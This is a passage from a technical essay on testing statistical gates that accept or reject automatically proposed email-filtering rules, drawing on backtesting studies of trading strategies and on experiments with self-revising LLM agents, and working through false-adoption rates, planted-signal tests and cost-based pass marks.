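To show that a gate works, a designer has to compare how often it accepts good rules with how often it accepts bad ones. Letting few bad rules through is not enough, because a gate that accepted one rule in a hundred at random would do the same.

Suppose the gate in the running example tests 1,000 rules, once each, on new mail. The true precision is 0.98 for 200 of the rules and 0.92 for the other 800. The table compares the gate with accepting rules at random at the same overall rate.

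| | Good rules accepted | Bad rules accepted | Share of accepted rules that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 190 of 200 right | 199 | 55 | 22% |
| Random acceptance | 51 | 204 | 80% |

Both methods reject about three quarters of the rules, but only the gate separates good rules from bad ones, so the rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two methods.

### Good strategies planted among noise

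In a real search, nobody knows which candidates are good. Zheng got around this by simulating searches with planted answers. Each search had 40 trading strategies with 322 days of returns. Thirty-five were pure noise, and the other five had a small constant gain added to every day's return. Zheng compared three ways of choosing:

- Pure search adopts the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio.
- The gate adopts the highest-scoring strategy that meets four conditions, or nothing if none does. The strategy must make money in at least three of four sub-periods, stay profitable without its best five days, have enough data for the size of its average return, and have a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95.
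- The random control makes the same choice as pure search but adopts it only some of the time, so that it adopts as often as the gate.

The table shows results from 400 searches per setting. Signal strength is the number of standard errors by which a planted strategy's average return should exceed zero. In the lower eight rows, all the strategies share the ups and downs of a real market, taken from 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds.

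| Strategies | Signal strength | False adoptions, pure search | Searches in which the gate adopted anything | False adoptions, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| Independent | 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Independent | 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.89 | 1.00 | 39% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.89 | 1.51 | 19% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
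| Correlation 0.89 | 2.51 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.89 | 4.00 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.96 | 0.99 | 42% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.96 | 1.53 | 18% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.96 | 2.51 | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.96 | 3.99 | 0% | 99% | 0% |

With weak signals, the gate removed nearly all false adoptions in five of six settings, but it adopted something in only 1–7% of searches. With signals above about 2.5, pure search was almost always right. At a signal of 2.51, the gate adopted nothing in about 60% of searches, and pure search would have chosen well in nearly all of those.

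The exception is the weakest setting, where 40% of the gate's adoptions were false, although Zheng's text gives the figure as zero. The gate made only about seven adoptions in 400 searches there, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Zheng's estimate of the gate's advantage in that setting is also unreliable. The gate leads the random control by 60 percentage points because all of the control's few adoptions happened to be false. But the control picks the same strategies as pure search, so in the long run it should be wrong 59% of the time, which shrinks the lead to 19 points. The other settings give better evidence. In the four weak-signal settings with real market data, the gate made about 68 adoptions and one was false, whereas random acceptance would have produced about 15 false ones.

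Beating a coin flip is a weak test, however, because requiring a higher Sharpe ratio would beat it too. The study therefore doesn't show that four conditions work better than one higher pass mark. Zheng tried a score cut-off as the control, but set it relative to the other candidates in the same search, so the top scorer always passed and the control was identical to pure search. A fixed cut-off would have avoided this. Removing the sample-size condition left the results unchanged, so at least that one of the four added nothing.

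Zheng also ran a version in which the 29 funds were the candidates. Pure search then picked a planted winner every time, and the gate only caused missed opportunities. A planted test therefore has to resemble the search it is meant to represent. The study covers a single market, its planted gains never fade the way real ones do, and it does not penalize missed discoveries.

### Gates that reject good candidates without warning

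Zheng's first version of the gate adopted nothing, even with a signal strength of 4.0. It calculated the conditions from each strategy's total return, which mostly reflected the market. The market's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.1%, compared with 0.7% for the part specific to each strategy, so even a good strategy looked like noise. The deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every planted signal at every strength. Once Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gate found a planted signal in 98% of searches at a strength of 4.0. If Zheng hadn't planted signals, the fault would have looked like a run of poor candidates.

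Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, found a similar fault in their own product. Their luck benchmark for the deflated Sharpe ratio assumed one year of data, however long the backtest was. In simulations with five years of data, the check passed only 1% of genuine strategies. With the correct benchmark, it passed 41% of them and still passed no pure-noise strategies.

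The simulation also showed that a change they had considered would have made the gate worse. Estimating the noise from the spread of scores within each search raised the scores but cut the AUC from 0.96 to 0.50, so the scores no longer distinguished genuine strategies from spurious ones.

An email gate can fail in the same way. If it used 14 days of mail and required the 59 flags that the exact test needs, it would reject at least half of rules like those in ADÉ's benchmark, even if none of those rules ever made a mistake.

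### A score that worked only in simulation

Santoni and colleagues built the MinervaScore, the robustness score that Zheng cites. It grades a trading strategy from 0 to 100 after a search has chosen it. It combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting and Hansen's test with checks on the length of the record and consistency across market conditions. A strategy scores 80 or more only if it passes all five checks.

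In simulated markets, the score had an AUC of 0.989. The deflated Sharpe ratio alone reached 0.988, so the other four checks barely improved the ranking.

The researchers then tested the score on real prices, with the analysis fixed in advance. They took 352 strategies, each chosen by a search on one US stock's prices from April 2016 to April 2018, and measured their Sharpe ratios over the next two years. The rank correlation between the score and those later Sharpe ratios was the 0.013 mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval −0.094 to 0.121). The deflated Sharpe ratio alone did no better, with a correlation of 0.006.

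This is only weak evidence that the score is useless. The median strategy lost money in the second period and none had passed all five checks, so there may have been few good strategies to find. The results were also noisy, because a Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, even unbiased two-year backtests would have a correlation of only about 0.15 with the next two years, which is about the smallest correlation the study was designed to detect. But a buyer of the score still has no evidence that it predicts real results. Success on planted signals shows that a gate can detect the kind of quality its designers planted, which may differ from the kind that matters in use.

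### Planting rules in an email gate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested gates on small Qwen models that solved school math problems and revised their own instructions. The starting instructions included one planted harmful line, and removing it brought a large, known gain. One version of the agent kept any revision that raised its score on 40 problems. It made about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. The other version used an always-valid test as its gate and made one change per run, removing the harmful line.

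ZayxShawn also ran the agents with no large gain available. Agents that kept every apparent improvement made 13–21 changes per run, while the gated agents averaged less than one. A gate should be tested both with and without a large gain available, because a gate that accepts nothing would look perfect when there is none to find.

The same approach would work for email rules:

1. Collect rules whose precision is known from a large labelled archive that the agent has never seen. With 5,000 flags, a precision of 0.97 has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. Include some useless rules, but make most of the bad ones near misses at 0.90 to 0.94, since almost any gate can reject a useless rule.
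2. Send the planted rules through the same software as the agent's own candidates, with as many other trials as in a real search. Keep these runs separate from live ones, so that a planted rule can't go live and the agent can't copy it.
3. Include searches that contain no good rule.
4. Record the share of rules accepted at each level of precision, and how often each condition rejects a good rule.
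5. Compare the gate with random acceptance and with a single score cut-off, both set to accept at the same rate.

If none of 59 planted bad rules passes, the company can be 95% confident that the gate accepts fewer than 5% of rules like them.

To test whether the gate stops an agent that fits its rules to known errors, someone can shuffle the labels on a copy of the search mail and let the agent revise its rules as usual. No revision can bring a real improvement on shuffled labels, so if a rule passes, the gate has accepted overfitting. Testing the gate only on finished rules can't show whether it stops such an agent.

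### What strictness costs

The exact test's pass marks keep bad rules out but also reject many good ones. The table shows how likely a rule with 200 flags is to pass at three of those marks, depending on its true precision.

| False flags allowed | Candidates the mark allows for | True precision 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.6% | 28% | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2% | 6% | 24% | 68% |
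| 1 | 100 | 0.04% | 1.6% | 9% | 40% |

A rule at 0.97 is clearly better than the standard of 0.95, yet it fails nearly three times in four as the only candidate and almost always as one of 100. Cutting the search from 100 candidates to ten raises its chance only from 1.6% to 6%. More data or a lower standard helps much more:

| Gate | Chance that a rule at 0.97 passes as the only candidate | As one of 100 candidates |
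|---|---|---|
| 200 flags, standard of 0.95 | 28% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 flags, standard of 0.95 | 94% | 40% |
| 200 flags, standard of 0.90 | 99% | 75% |

A lower standard is reasonable if the rule gets less autonomy. For example, a rule that has shown precision above 0.90 might be allowed to add warnings to messages, while quarantining them would still require 0.95.

Santoni and colleagues' simulations show the same effects in trading. In searches of 300 candidates that included a genuine strategy, the winner passed all five checks 17% of the time with five years of data and 73% with twenty. With five years of data, the pass rate fell from about 20% in small searches to 7% in searches of 2,000 or more, partly because candidates with no real edge beat the genuine strategy by luck more often.

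A strict gate can also hold back an agent that is making real progress. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compared keeping every apparent improvement with keeping only statistically significant ones. On a task of sorting questions by type, with 16 questions used for selection, the significance test allowed only three changes in 16 runs. On questions not used for selection, one model gained 6.3 percentage points with the test and 13.7 without it, while another gained 1.8 with the test and 14.0 without it. With 64 selection questions, the test reduced the gain by only about 4 to 6 points. On the other two tasks, there was little to gain under either rule.

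A stricter gate doesn't always reduce performance. *SAGE* (2026) tested a statistical gate for agents that revise their own skills and reported that it had the highest final score in all 20 settings. As in Zheng's study, the benefit depended on how often the search would have gone wrong without the gate. It was largest where the ordinary gate had let in the most changes that broke something, and it disappeared where there were few such changes to stop.

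### Setting the standard by cost

*Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) says investors have a reason to prefer strict tests, because a false discovery loses them money while missing a real one is only a lost opportunity. Email is different because a missed attack can also do damage.

Suppose a wrongful quarantine costs a company $95 on average and a delivered attack costs $5, because most attacks fail. These figures are invented, and a real company would have to estimate its own. A rule that flags 200 messages a month with a precision of 0.98 stops 196 attacks, worth $980, and wrongly quarantines four messages, at a cost of $380. It saves $600 a month. At 0.92, it stops $920 of harm and causes $1,520, for a net loss of $600. The break-even precision is

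cost of a wrongful quarantine / (cost of a wrongful quarantine + cost of a missed attack)

which here is 95/100, or 0.95. A standard of 0.95 therefore implies that a wrongful quarantine is 19 times as costly as a missed attack, and ADÉ's preset of 99% implies 99 times.

| Situation | Wrongful quarantine | Missed attack | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, message recoverable on request | $95 | $5 | 0.95 |
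| The rule deletes messages permanently | $495 | $5 | 0.99 |
| The recipient is told at once and can get the message back | $5 | $5 | 0.50 |
| Payment fraud, where a few attacks cost a great deal | $95 | $95 | 0.50 |

One standard for every rule is therefore hard to justify. A company can also set a stricter standard for the mail where mistakes matter most, such as messages from courts or major customers. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar separate check for each category of task, using agents that edit their own prompts. Without the check, performance in some category fell badly in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. This happened in none of 30 runs when the gate compared every category with its starting level. Comparing each version only with the previous one is a weaker check, because small losses can add up.

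### Setting the accepted risk by cost

The break-even precision sets the standard, but the designer also has to decide how much risk to accept of passing a rule below it. The usual 5% is a convention. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews methods that instead weigh each kind of error by its cost and by how often it can arise. For a gate, the expected loss per rule is

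(share of bad rules × chance that one passes × cost of accepting it) + (share of good rules × chance that one fails × cost of rejecting it)

The next table applies this to the 1,000 rules from the start of the section, each tested once on 200 new flags. If a bad rule passes, it runs for three months and costs $1,800. Three months is realistic because, even if people audited every message the rule flagged, the demotion test described earlier would need nearly 600 cases on average to catch a rule at 0.92. If a good rule fails, it goes to a human. The delay costs $150 if the human approves the rule after a week, or $1,800 if nobody looks at it for three months.

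| False flags allowed | Bad rules accepted | Good rules rejected | Total loss, review within a week | Total loss, no review for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 153 | $23,000 | $275,400 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 74 | $11,500 | $134,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 22 | **$7,600** | $43,400 |
| 7 | 6 | 10 | $12,900 | **$29,200** |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | $26,900 | $33,500 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.5 | $99,600 | $100,400 |

The best limit is 6 false flags with prompt review and 7 without it. The original gate's limit of 10 is too loose in both cases, and the exact test's limit of 4 is too strict. By that test's calculation, a rule at exactly 0.95 has a 12% chance of passing with a limit of 6 and a 21% chance with a limit of 7. These risks are acceptable because a rule just below the break-even point does little harm. At 0.94, it would lose $200 a month.

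The best limit also depends on what share of the agent's rules are good. If only 2% were good, the best limit with prompt review would fall from 6 to 4, because there would be more bad rules to keep out and far fewer good ones to delay. A company can estimate this share from its trial ledger and audits of earlier rules.

A rule that flags ten times as many messages makes both kinds of error ten times as serious, so the best pass mark stays the same, but more test data becomes worth collecting. A sudden surge can do far more harm than the usual harm per message suggests, but a daily limit handles that better than a stricter pass mark.

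### Loose gates with quick reversal

A loose gate makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. If recipients learn of each quarantine immediately and can retrieve the message, the break-even precision in the example falls to 0.50. A rule then needs five flags without an error to pass the exact test, instead of 59, and could take effect on the first day of a phishing campaign. Under a strict gate, the campaign might end before the rule had enough flags to pass. ZayxShawn likewise calls a strict gate the wrong tool when the expected gains are tiny and missing an improvement does more harm than making a mistaken change.

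But quick reversal has to work in practice. Recipients who can release their own mail can also release a convincing attack, and people who receive many notices may stop reading them. Some harm remains even after a message is released, for example if a deadline has passed. Small faults also add up across rules. If a company activated all 800 rules at 0.92, the rules would wrongly quarantine 12,800 messages a month, although each rule alone would look nearly good enough.

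The loose gate is therefore better for warnings and for quarantines that recipients can see and quickly have reversed. Deleting mail or blocking a payment calls for the strict gate. A new rule that passes the loose gate can start with a cap of perhaps ten messages a day, and the company can use the labels from those messages to decide whether the rule passes the strict gate.
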